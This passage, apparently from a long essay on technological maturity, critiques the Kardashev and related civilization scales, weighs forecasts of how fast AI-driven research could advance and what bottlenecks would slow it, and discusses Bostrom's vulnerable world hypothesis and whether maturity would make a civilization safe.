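A civilization could also use a great deal of energy crudely. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) points out that the scale ranks a civilization that wastes its energy the same as one that uses equal power for sophisticated computation. A society could surround its star with simple mirrors and boilers, become Type II, and still have no cure for cancer. Even life without technology can score well. According to the Ĝ survey, all life on Earth has a *K* of 0.89, which is higher than the value for human industry.

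Ćirković takes the opposite case from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which people live as software in computers so small and efficient that nobody could detect them from another star. They could carry out enormous engineering projects but have no wish to. Since Bostrom counts capabilities that a civilization could quickly deploy, these people might be fully mature even with a *K* below ours.

Energy use can also fall while technology advances. In the United States, energy use per person has fallen by roughly a fifth since 1979, while economic output per person has about doubled. Some of the fall happened because factories moved abroad, but cars, lamps and power stations also became more efficient.

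Computing is the most extreme example. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* calculates how many operations per second humanity could perform if it spent all its energy on computing. The result is about 10<sup>12</sup> for 1950 with ENIAC, an early electronic computer, and 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> for 2025 with the supercomputer El Capitan. Humanity's energy supply grew only sixfold in that time, which raised *K* from 0.65 to 0.73. The rest of the increase came from more efficient computers.

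The scale is still useful to astronomers, because a civilization has to get rid of the energy it uses as heat, which telescopes might detect, unlike advances such as a cure for cancer. Ćirković defends the scale mainly on these grounds, and *A Less Terrifying Universe?* calls it crude but says there is no obvious better replacement.

### Ten scenarios for the next thousand years

Kardashev assumed that energy use would keep growing. In *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024) tried to construct futures for the technosphere (everything a civilization has built) without assuming this. They listed two kinds of economy, four kinds of government and two kinds of social order, which gives 16 combinations. Five features of technology, such as whether it is spread over one planet or several, can be combined in 360 ways. Pairing each of these with each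 of the 16 gives 5,760 possible futures.

The researchers then threw out combinations that seemed inconsistent, such as rule by one person in a society without a hierarchy. The AI model Claude drafted arguments about each pair of features, and the researchers made the decisions. After merging similar cases, they had ten scenarios. For each one, they worked out how many people there would be, where those people would live and how they would meet their needs.

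*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates technological growth interrupted by collapses. Each year, technology rises by a fixed amount and a stock of resources shrinks. Civilization collapses if the resources run out or a random disaster strikes. It then loses some of its technology and, after a delay of up to about a century, regains part of its original resources and starts again. Blanco and colleagues ran each scenario 200 times.

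These are six of the ten, with *K* calculated from the energy figures:

| Scenario | People | *K* | Energy growth per year | Average collapses in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living with the Land: simple tools and crafts | 400 million | 0.60 | none | 6.6 |
| Golden Age: plenty for everyone, power widely shared | 10 billion | 0.74 | none | 0 |
| Big Brother Is Watching: a dictator rations scarce resources | 30 billion | 0.78 | 0.12% | almost 10 |
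| Out of Eden: autonomous machines across the solar system | 30 billion | 0.78 | none | 0 |
| Sword of Damocles: fragile engineering controls nature | 200 billion | 0.88 | 0.35% | 4.5 |
| Deus Ex Machina: conscious AI leaves Earth and expands | 200 trillion | 1.15 | 0.98% | 1.5 |

Of the ten scenarios, five end with stable energy use, four are still growing, and one swings between growth and collapse. Only Deus Ex Machina grows at about Kardashev's 1% rate and passes Sagan's Type I. A companion paper, also called *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2024), therefore treats Kardashev's types as upper limits on the starlight available within a region rather than stages that civilizations pass through. In most scenarios, technology spreads far beyond Earth while energy use stays below Type I.

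The scenarios show that rapid growth is only one possibility, but their energy figures are weak evidence. Haqq-Misra and colleagues multiplied each scenario's population by 75 billion joules per person per year, about today's world average. *K* therefore measures only population here, so a dictatorship with widespread shortages gets the same score as a civilization with machines from Mercury to the edge of the solar system. The assumption also contradicts the description of Deus Ex Machina, which is supposed to have solar collectors that capture a large fraction of the Sun's energy but is listed as using less than a billionth of the Sun's output.

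The collapses likewise follow largely from the assumptions. Seven of the ten scenarios collapsed in every run. Deus Ex Machina, for example, starts with 900 units of resources and uses 1.3 a year, so it has to run out after about 690 years. Golden Age and Out of Eden use up no resources and face no disasters, so they can't collapse. Blanco and colleagues acknowledge that these values are not based on observation. Their more useful finding is that the results depend most on how quickly a civilization uses up its resources and how much it gets back after a collapse. In Sword of Damocles, the risk of disaster matters more.

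### Information, size and efficiency

Sagan also proposed grading civilizations by how much they know. He gave the letter A to a civilization with a million different bits of information and moved up one letter for each factor of ten. Humanity, with 10<sup>13</sup> bits, was an H in 1973. Robert Gray later put information on the same kind of numerical scale as energy. Humanity now stores about 10<sup>23</sup> bits, which gives 1.7 on Gray's scale, though this total includes many duplicate files and Sagan's did not.

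An information scale measures the right kind of thing, since Bostrom defines technology as useful information that people can pass on. But it measures only the amount of information, not its usefulness. For example, the instructions for making penicillin take up far less space than a film, though they are more useful.

The cosmologist John Barrow ranked civilizations by the smallest things they can manipulate. His reasoning was that controlling large things takes huge amounts of energy, while people had found it cheaper to work on a small scale. The sizes below follow *Black Holes* (2011), a paper that combines Barrow's scale with Kardashev's, except that it makes atoms ten times too small:

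| Barrow's level | What the civilization can manipulate | Typical size in metres | Human example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-minus | Objects of its members' own size | 1 | Houses and mines |
| II-minus | Genes | 10<sup>−7</sup> | Bacteria that make insulin |
| III-minus | Molecules | 10<sup>−9</sup> | New materials |
| IV-minus | Single atoms | 10<sup>−10</sup> | Atoms positioned one by one in 1990 |
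| V-minus | Atomic nuclei | 10<sup>−15</sup> | Nuclear reactors |
| VI-minus | Elementary particles | 10<sup>−18</sup> | Setting the spin of one electron |
| Ω-minus | Space and time | 10<sup>−35</sup> | None |

Humanity's place on Barrow's scale depends on what counts as manipulating something. In 1998 Barrow thought people had only just entered the atomic level. The technological capability paper puts humanity at VI-minus because laboratories can control the spin of a single electron, but Barrow meant that level to involve building complex structures out of particles, which nobody can do. Reaching a smaller scale also doesn't mean mastering the larger ones. Physicists could set the spin of an electron long before anyone could design a good enzyme, and most medical problems are still unsolved at the level of molecules.

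Efficiency is the most promising of these measures because it compares a civilization with a physical limit. The capability paper adds an efficiency index to *K*:

*B* = (1/10) log<sub>10</sub>(*ε*<sub>0</sub>/*ε*).

Here *ε* is the energy a civilization spends to set one bit, and *ε*<sub>0</sub> is Landauer's limit at the present temperature of space, 2.6 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules. Switching a modern logic gate takes about 1.5 × 10<sup>−15</sup> joules, including losses at the power station, so *B* is −0.78. A tenfold gain in efficiency counts as much as a tenfold gain in power, so reaching Landauer's limit would raise humanity's score by 0.78, while reaching Sagan's Type I would raise it by only 0.27.

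This describes progress in computing much better than *K* alone. But the index counts operations regardless of what they achieve, so, as the paper acknowledges, a random pattern scores the same as a working machine with as many specified bits. The index also doesn't show whether a civilization has cured ageing or learned how to prevent wars.

Ćirković also reviews the futurist Zoltán Galántai's proposal to rank civilizations by the disasters they could survive. The scale runs from civilizations that a local disaster could destroy to those that nothing could destroy. Ćirković objects that astronomers would struggle to observe this resilience from a distance. That wouldn't matter to a civilization assessing itself, but survival depends on luck and choices as well as technology.

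### What a measure of maturity would need

Maturity means being close to the maximum, so a measure of it needs to include the maximum. The measure would list important basic capabilities and, for each one, compare the best a civilization could do at short notice with the best anyone could ever do. Humanity could already make this comparison for a few technologies, such as electric motors, solar cells and AI chips.

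Even these lines involve judgment. Published figures for the energy needed to switch a transistor or gate range from 3.2 × 10<sup>−17</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>−15</sup> joules, partly because some include the wiring. These figures are roughly 10,000 to a million times Landauer's limit at room temperature. Nobody knows the limits for medicine and government.

Combining the lines into one number would be harder still. Suppose one civilization has perfected its engines and computers but can't treat infections, while another has perfect medicine but relies on steam engines. Which of them is closer to maturity depends on how much each capability matters, and physics doesn't determine that. An average could also hide a single missing capability that holds everything else back.

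The list itself would be incomplete. An engineer writing one in 1900 might have included flight, cheap steel and a cure for tuberculosis, but probably not programmable computers. A civilization could therefore reach the limit for every capability on the list and still be far from mature. This means that no list can confirm maturity, although one large gap in an important capability is enough to rule it out.

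## How fast could AI-driven research reach maturity?

AI could plausibly compress many decades of technological progress into a few years, but full maturity would probably take much longer. Rapid progress in a few fields is enough to produce a few striking inventions, but maturity also requires mastering the hardest capabilities and making progress in fields where experiments are slow.

### A century in a decade, or less

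In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that once AI can replace human researchers, a century of progress will more likely than not take less than a decade. They ask readers to imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 at ten times the speed. Astronauts would have reached the Moon in mid-1929, and the first atomic bomb test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of fission.

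Their estimate uses the equation for the production of ideas from the discussion of research productivity, with one addition:

*Ȧ*/*A* = *αS*<sup>*λ*</sup>*A*<sup>−*β*</sup>.

As before, *A* is the level of technology, *S* is research effort, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The new exponent *λ* is below 1 because researchers working at the same time often duplicate one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse use *λ* = 0.75 and *β* = 2.4. If research effort grows by 4% a year, technology grows by 0.75 × 4% / 2.4 = 1.25% a year.

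To make technology grow ten times as fast, research effort must first jump by a factor of 10<sup>1/0.75</sup>, or 21.5. It must then grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, because ideas also get harder to find ten times as fast. After a decade, research effort is

21.5 × 1.4<sup>10</sup> ≈ 620

times its original level. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to provide far more than that. In their conservative scenario, developers can no longer make training runs bigger, yet AI research effort still grows fivefold a year for the decade after it matches human effort. That is a ten-million-fold increase, which in the model produces over 300 years of progress.

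Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar forecast for biology in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He expects them to achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. His main argument is that about one major discovery a year drives most of the progress in biology, and that people often could have made these discoveries much earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. The delay suggests that they lacked insight more than equipment.

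Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one year. These views are consistent because he thinks many projects can run in parallel, but each still needs a certain number of experiments done in sequence.

Ajeya Cotra, who studies the future of AI, expects faster progress. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes her as writing that a population of superhuman AIs would likely develop "truly sci-fi technologies" within a year or two, such as molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light. She also told Rob Wiblin in an 80,000 Hours interview that there was a pretty good chance of something like 10,000 years of progress by 2050. In the same interview, she traced many disagreements about AI to different expectations of how much it would speed up science and manufacturing.

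Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) also mention the prospect of a fast approach to maturity in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, describing a "fast climb" to a surprisingly high ceiling. They assume this in order to discuss policy, and say they are not trying to show it is plausible.

### What AI adds to research in late 2026

AI has already proved famous theorems, but most technology also requires experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments, using eight open-ended problems in AI research. The tested model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, did the programming. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and used the best human attempt at each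 problem as the standard.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with chip time as that standard (95% confidence interval: 1.15 to 4.37). An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results, regardless of how much chip time they used, has doubled only about every 15 months.

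Jaffe and Sherburn examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found no components new to the literature. The human experts' submissions had none either, so the problems may not have needed them, and the result doesn't necessarily mean that AI only recombines what people have published.

Real research is also messier than these tests, in which a model could usually get its work scored within ten minutes. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four of the problems, so the models had to work out how to measure progress. Opus 5.0, an older model, was then roughly half as efficient, although four problems are too few to be confident about the size of the drop.

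AI may be worse at judging which problems deserve attention. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model in the original tests, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Evidence from outside computing is more limited but encouraging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports that the company's general-purpose models designed proteins using reasoning and code. For each of five targets, laboratory tests found evidence that some of the designs bound. Even if most designs failed, a laboratory could compensate by testing many at once. For example, if each design had an independent 10% chance of binding, testing 29 would give about a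 95% chance of at least one success. However, a protein that binds to its target is still a long way from being a safe drug.

### What more intelligence cannot hurry

Suppose people would need 100 years to develop some technology, including 5 years of waiting that nobody can shorten. If AI does everything else 100 times faster, the other 95 years shrink to 0.95, and the total is about 6 years. Making the AI infinitely fast would save only another 11 months.

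| Share of the 100 years that nobody can shorten | Everything else 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.9 years | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |
| 5% | 14.5 years | 6.0 years | 5.1 years |
| 20% | 28 years | 20.8 years | 20.1 years |

If near-light-speed spacecraft are a century away at the human pace, Cotra's forecast of a year or two can come true only if unavoidable waiting makes up less than 2% of that century. But only waiting on the longest chain of dependent steps counts toward that 2%. A thousand five-year drug trials take five years in all if they run at the same time.

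**Serial experiments.** Running experiments in parallel helps until each stage needs only one round. Suppose a project needs ten successes, each building on the last, and every attempt has a 10% chance of success. Testing one design at a time takes 100 rounds on average, while testing 29 at a time takes between 10 and 11. Even an unlimited number of laboratories would need 10 rounds, unless someone found a way to skip a stage. Ten rounds would take less than a year if each lasted a month, but three decades if each lasted three years.

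**Biology and clinical trials.** Experiments have to wait for cells and animals to grow. Amodei argues that many clinical trials are slow mainly because the drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. The number of patients required falls with the square of the effect, so a drug with five times the benefit needs a twenty-fifth as many. He thinks very effective drugs could get from start to finish in about a year. A large effect wouldn't speed up trials of drugs against ageing much, because their benefits might take decades to appear. For those drugs, he suggests researchers most need reliable biological markers of ageing to show early whether a treatment is working.

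**Computing power.** AI researchers and many of their experiments run on chips, so a company that gives more chips to the researchers has fewer for the experiments. TasteVal shows that better judgment can get more out of the same chips, but some experiments are large training runs that take months.

The time it takes to build machines could limit the speed of AI-driven research. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligence would help them much, except by speeding up the construction of a bigger accelerator. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a high-tech factory or power station usually takes one to three years to build, although Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in ten months.

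**Materials and energy.** A new machine may need more of some metals than mines currently produce and more electricity than power stations can yet supply. Expanding either supply means building more machines, so these delays can add up.

**Regulation and consent.** After Pfizer and BioNTech announced the results of their COVID vaccine trial, almost a month passed before US regulators held a key meeting about authorising the vaccine. They must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. For AIs that think 100 times as fast as people, that month would be equivalent to eight years. Amodei adds that a well-behaved AI would not break laws or experiment on people without their consent, even to save time. Governments could change the rules, and MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that in the case of industrial growth only a few countries would need to do so. But people would still have to agree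 to take part in trials.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

Economists have a general way to describe these bottlenecks. Let *C* be the amount of thinking that goes into research and *P* the physical inputs, such as laboratories and technicians, and set both to 1 at the start. Total research effort is then

*S* = (0.7*C*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + 0.3*P*<sup>*ρ*</sup>)<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>.

The weight of 0.7 is roughly the share of research spending that goes on labour. The number *ρ* determines how well one input can replace the other, which economists express as the elasticity of substitution, *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*). When *σ* is zero, neither input can replace the other, so the scarcer one limits progress. An air force with ten planes, for example, gains nothing from an eleventh pilot. When *σ* is between 0 and 1, more thinking helps, but only up to a limit, because as *C* grows without bound, the term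 with *C* vanishes and *S* approaches 0.3<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>*P*.

| Elasticity of substitution, *σ* | Greatest increase in research effort from thinking alone |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 3.3 times |
| 0.8 | 123 times |
| 0.9 | 51,000 times |
| 1 | unlimited |

Making a century of progress in a decade requires roughly a 600-fold increase in research effort, which is possible with a fixed stock of laboratories only if *σ* is above about 0.84. When MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for physical inputs, they assume that *σ* is exactly 1. Thinking then has to increase by a factor of 600<sup>1/0.7</sup>, or about 9,300, far below the factor of ten million in their conservative scenario. Their conclusion therefore depends heavily on the value of *σ*, which nobody has measured under anything like these conditions. Whether *σ* is 0.8 or 0.9 matters more than whether AI research effort grows a millionfold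 or a trillionfold.

They also tried a formula in which growth rises only with the logarithm of research effort, because so much of the remaining work is waiting. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then raises the growth of technology from 1.5% a year to 19.6%, which is still more than ten times as fast. But this formula ignores the tendency of ideas to get harder to find, and they concede that the case looks less clear when that is included.

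The best reply is that intelligence can change which experiments are necessary. Researchers can reanalyse old data, run simulations, or invent a test in a dish to replace one in animals. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and determining them by experiment would have taken laboratories an enormous amount of work. But AlphaFold was trained on structures from decades of experiments, and experiments can still reveal things about a protein that it can't.

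TasteVal measures this kind of substitution directly, since a model that needs less chip time for the same result has replaced some experiments with thought. Jaffe and Sherburn also forced Opus 5.0 to keep thinking between experiments. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, though the uncertainty was large enough that there may have been no gain, and the total cost rose by 53%. In another test, models predicted the results of 1,173 experiments and closed about half the gap between the error of a naive guess and the error that random variation makes unavoidable. A researcher who could close the rest of the gap would rarely need to run experiments of that kind.

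This evidence suggests that thought can replace a useful share of experiments, but it all comes from computing, where experiments are cheap and similar ones have often been published. Whether thought can replace nearly all experiments in medicine or materials science is much less certain.

### Machines that build machines

The limit in the economic formula is proportional to *P*, so more laboratories and factories would raise it. With *σ* = 0.8, for example, five times the physical inputs would be enough for a century of progress in a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI and robots to provide these inputs through an "industrial explosion". At present, factories need human workers, so the supply of workers limits industrial growth. If robots could do almost all physical work, they could build more robots, along with the mines, factories and power stations to supply them.

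The research organisation Forethought divides this process into three stages. AI first directs human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots then replace those workers and build more robots. Finally, much smaller machines reproduce even faster, perhaps doubling in number within days, as fruit fly populations can.

Forethought guesses that the number of robots would at first double in about a year. One of its calculations starts with US manufacturing, which in 2022 produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all that output had been new capital, the stock would have doubled in about two years, and Forethought expects better management by AI to shorten that time. The calculation leaves out mines, power stations and other industries that would have to double too, so a year seems optimistic.

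The first few doublings matter most. Manufacturers have made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots so far. Five percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth could power about 10<sup>14</sup> robots that each use 100 watts, as a human body does. Getting there takes 30 doublings, or 30 years at one doubling a year. But products usually get cheaper as companies make more of them, and Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the robot population. If it takes three, the total time is

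3 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) ≈ 6 years.

If the number of robots could never double faster than a rat population, which takes about six weeks, the total time would rise only to about 8 years. If the first doublings took three years each instead of one, it would be about 19 years. The length of the first doublings therefore matters much more than how fast robots could eventually multiply.

Epoch AI describes a more detailed design by Damon Binder for a minimal solar power system. He found that an economy with abundant robot labour could double such a system in weeks. Existing technology is far from this, since a silicon panel now takes roughly a year to generate the energy used to make it. Even if a solar industry used all its power to make more panels, it could double in six weeks only if each panel generated the energy used to make it within about nine weeks. A power supply growing this fast would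 remove one bottleneck, but chip factories and hospitals might still grow more slowly.

### How hard is each technology?

Epoch AI argues that debates about AI and the future have focused on how capable AI will become, while almost nobody has estimated how hard particular technologies are to develop. It thinks AI would quite plausibly improve very quickly once it automates AI research, but that alone doesn't imply that nanotechnology would follow within two years. A common shortcut is to guess that people would need 500 years and divide by 100 because AI is 100 times faster. The resulting estimate of five years is no more reliable than the guess of 500, and it assumes that none of that time would be spent waiting.

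Epoch AI proposes a method with three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it concretely.
2. State assumptions about the AI, such as how many workers there are, how fast they think and what machines they control.
3. Estimate how long those workers would need, or what resources they would use.

This combines exploratory engineering with explicit assumptions about AI. Binder's work is the only public example that Epoch AI could think of.

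To illustrate how the method might work, suppose that a million AI researchers are developing a treatment that halts ageing. They work 100 times as fast as people, control as many laboratories as they can use, and need three rounds of animal experiments, one after another, followed by a human trial. If each round has to follow mice until they die of old age, it takes about three years. With a five-year human trial, the project takes 14 years plus a little thinking time. If a reliable marker of ageing cut each round to six months and the trial to two years, the project would take three and a half years plus thinking time. These numbers are only illustrative, but in this example a good marker could save far more time than another million AI researchers.

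Epoch AI answers the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do by starting with AIs that are only as good as the best human experts. If a billion of those could develop nanotechnology in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. The method is therefore better at showing that something could happen quickly than that it couldn't, since a superintelligence might find a shortcut that no human expert would think of.

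Estimates for particular technologies would also be more useful than forecasts of economic growth. Even if we knew that world output would rise a hundredfold, we would not know whether anyone could upload a brain or reach another star.

### The case for slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the world over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Rapid progress in the laboratory does not automatically speed up adoption. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work instead of only replacing the steam engine with a motor. Narayanan and Kapoor think that adoption will be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous,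 as in medicine. They also think that developers of products such as self-driving cars can learn some things only by gradually introducing the products in the real world.

This view allows for fast progress on benchmarks and slow change elsewhere, so high scores on tests like TasteVal are not strong evidence against it. A better objection is that electricity was a tool people had to adapt to. If AI could run a factory by itself, somebody could build a new factory around it without waiting for the managers of existing ones to reorganise. In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an essay with contributors to *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely rapid progress. Both sides agreed that strong artificial general intelligence would not be a normal technology if developers built and deployed it soon. Much of their disagreement is therefore about when such AI will arrive.

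Slow adoption would delay the benefits of technology more than it would delay maturity. Bostrom counts a capability as available if a civilization could quickly deploy it, so a cure still counts even if hospitals are slow to use it. But if laboratories and factories were slow to adopt AI, research would slow down and maturity would come later.

### From the first technologies to the last

MacAskill and Moorhouse have a good answer to many of the bottlenecks. A century of progress is an average across fields, so fast progress in mathematics, computing and simulation could make up for none at all in medicine or particle physics. But this answer doesn't work for maturity, because a civilization with perfect software and present-day medicine would still be far from the greatest control over nature it could achieve.

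The gap between the first capabilities and the last can be very large even when all of them are equally hard. Suppose there are 1,000 important capabilities, and each has a constant, independent hazard rate of 10% a year, so that it takes ten years to arrive on average. The first arrives after about four days. Half of them have arrived after 7 years, 90% after 23 and 99% after 46. The last takes about

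10 × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/1000) ≈ 75 years.

The wait for the last capability would be long, even though people who saw about 95 major breakthroughs in the first year might well conclude that maturity was close. In reality, some capabilities would be much harder than others, which would make the wait even longer. A civilization might count as mature without the last few capabilities, but the completion conjecture requires them all.

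The time needed also depends on how much technology can still improve. Nobody knows how much more productive a mature civilization would be, but suppose the factor is a million. At 1.25% a year, technology would take about 1,100 years to improve that much. At a century of progress per decade, it would take about 110 years. If research effort grew fivefold every year, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, their equation gives about 30 years. By then AI would have completed most of the 23 orders of magnitude of growth that Forethought thinks is possible with energy collected on Earth.

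Amodei similarly thinks AI could help cure most diseases within 5 to 10 years, but that mind uploading would probably take longer, even though he is almost certain it is possible in principle. Some capabilities would also take a long time to test. A probe sent to the nearest star at half the speed of light would take eight and a half years to arrive, and its first report would take more than four years to come back. If the probe failed on arrival, the engineers would need nearly 13 more years to find out whether their next design worked.

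## Would technological maturity make a civilization safe?

A technologically mature civilization would be harder to destroy than ours, but maturity alone would not make it safe. It would have superintelligent advice, few dangerous discoveries left to make, and perhaps settlements around many stars. It could also have almost every destructive capability that physics allows, with little hope of inventing a better defence.

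### Bostrom's case for safety

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom suggests that a civilization that reaches maturity in good shape would probably stay that way. Once it has many self-sustaining colonies in space, no disaster confined to one planet can kill everyone. It has fewer dangerous technologies left to discover. It is also superintelligent, or has superintelligent advisers, so it can foresee dangers better, and it has the technology to act against a great many of them. He thinks the main remaining threat might be intelligent outsiders, such as extraterrestrials or, if we live in a simulation, whoever runs it.

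Colonies would protect a civilization well against local disasters. If each of ten planets had an independent 1% chance of being destroyed in a given century, the chance of losing all ten in that century would be 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>. But a newly mature civilization may still live on one planet, and colonies don't help against a disaster that spreads between them.

A technologically mature civilization would no longer risk stumbling on a dangerous new technology, but it could still be harmed by the ones it already had. Nuclear weapons, for example, have already been discovered, but governments still have to avoid using them year after year.

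Bostrom's optimism also depends partly on how he classifies risks. He counts a mature civilization that starts well but is bound to degenerate as a flawed realization, not as ruin after maturity. A civilization that has avoided a flawed realization must therefore already have solved any coordination problem that would have doomed it. So even if he is right that ruin in this narrower sense is unlikely, a civilization could still face a high risk of decay after reaching maturity.

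He warns that if humanity splits into competing factions on the way to maturity, it may never be able to reunite. War between the factions could destroy much of what they have, though he thinks a treaty or conquest would probably end it eventually. Competition among huge numbers of machine minds could favour traits that nobody values. The factions might also waste resources in a race to claim space. If each of them burned half the usable matter in every star system to reach the next one slightly sooner, none would gain a lead.

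### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. We can't put a ball back, because we can't un-invent a technology. Bostrom says we have avoided drawing a black ball so far only through luck.

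His main example is nuclear weapons, which need a material that is very hard to produce. If anyone could have made a bomb at home from common materials, governments could hardly have confiscated all the materials or kept the method secret forever. Nearly everyone would have behaved well, but if even one in ten million people were willing to destroy a city, that would be 800 people in a world of 8 billion.

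The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everybody opposes;
- the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when national security is at stake;
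- people and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if humanity would survive. He leaves open whether it is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

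The completion conjecture makes black balls more worrying because it implies that continued research will produce weapons as well as cures and engines. If the urn contains a black ball and research continues, Bostrom writes, "we will eventually reach it and pull it out".

A civilization approaching technological maturity should also acquire defences, including better institutions. In Bostrom's terms, a vulnerability opens when people discover an easy way to cause devastation, and closes when they can affordably prevent the damage. But the conjecture does not predict whether the danger or the defence will come first. Suppose a new weapon brings a 1% chance of devastation each year until somebody develops a defence. The total risk is about 18% if the defence comes 20 years after the weapon, and zero if the defence comes first.

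If AI made both the weapon and the defence arrive ten times faster, the gap would shrink to two years and the risk to 2%. But AI might not speed them up equally. If the weapon needed only a clever design and the defence needed two decades of construction, faster research would bring the danger forward without shortening the gap.

### Attack and defence at the limit

Some vulnerabilities may never go away. If no defence is possible and people don't lose the dangerous technology, the world becomes what Bostrom calls "permanently vulnerable". A mature civilization has hardly anything left to invent, so a defender who is losing has little hope of a better technology, and the balance between attack and defence stays roughly fixed by the laws of physics.

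The balance between attack and defence could differ from one kind of conflict to another. Defence has a permanent advantage in one kind of encryption. If two people share a random key as long as their message and use it only once, no computer can break the code, because every possible message of that length is equally consistent with what an eavesdropper sees. Attack has the advantage when a nuclear bomb explodes nearby. Nuclear reactions release about a million times as much energy per atom as it takes to break chemical bonds, so no ordinary material could protect a city at close range. The best defences are to stop the bomb from arriving or to be far away when it explodes.

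In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) uses the term "recipes for ruin" for simple, immensely destructive things that almost anyone could do. He once thought that the laws of physics and a civilization's existing technology determined whether such recipes exist, but now thinks that accidents of history matter too. For example, whether a germ can cause a pandemic depends on the immune systems that people happen to have.

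Nielsen also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium. Carbon dioxide puts out most fires, so the planet's inhabitants would never have seen one and would find the idea absurd. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could set the whole surface alight. The same laws of physics apply on Earth, where the sand doesn't burn.

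A mature civilization could change many of these facts. Minds that run on computers can't catch flu, and a society that can redesign its members' motives might ensure that none of them wants to destroy it. But a mature civilization could also make itself more fragile. For example, if all its minds ran the same software, a single flaw might leave them all vulnerable.

Nielsen proposes the "Friendly World Hypothesis" as an alternative to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. It holds that people are extremely unlikely to gain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are now. He calls it only a rough converse of Bostrom's hypothesis and expects a continuum of positions between the two. Both could be true, because if a technology were almost certain to kill a fifth of humanity but not to end civilization, the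 world would be vulnerable by Bostrom's definition and could still be friendly by Nielsen's.

### Mapping the dangers in advance

Bostrom's urn suggests that invention is largely blind. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that people could look into the urn first, find the black balls and leave them there. He proposes mapping possible technologies to show which inventions depend on which others, as "tech trees" do in strategy games. Researchers could then mark the dangerous branches and decide which work to avoid. To the objection that technology is too complicated to map, he replies that a good mechanic can repair a car without a precise description of all its parts, and that many tasks experts once called impossible later became routine.

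Even a rough map of "black balls", technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them, could help people develop defences before the weapons they are meant to stop. But the map might miss the most dangerous inventions, because they may depend on science that nobody has yet. A detailed map could also be dangerous, because it would spread dangerous knowledge widely. Bostrom describes a smaller version of this problem, in which a scientist discovers an easy route to mass destruction. Colleagues won't avoid that line of research unless they know why, but telling them spreads the secret.

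A civilization could probably reach technological maturity without inventing every "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. But if the power to destroy a civilization counts as an important basic capability, and research in general continues, the completion conjecture implies that somebody will obtain that power.

Ćirković also proposes reducing the number of people who want to destroy civilization. He argues that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalize many of them, and names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards kill her father. His evidence is mostly literary and historical, but if he is right, heavy surveillance meant to catch such people might radicalize others.

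### Could one disaster end a galactic civilization?

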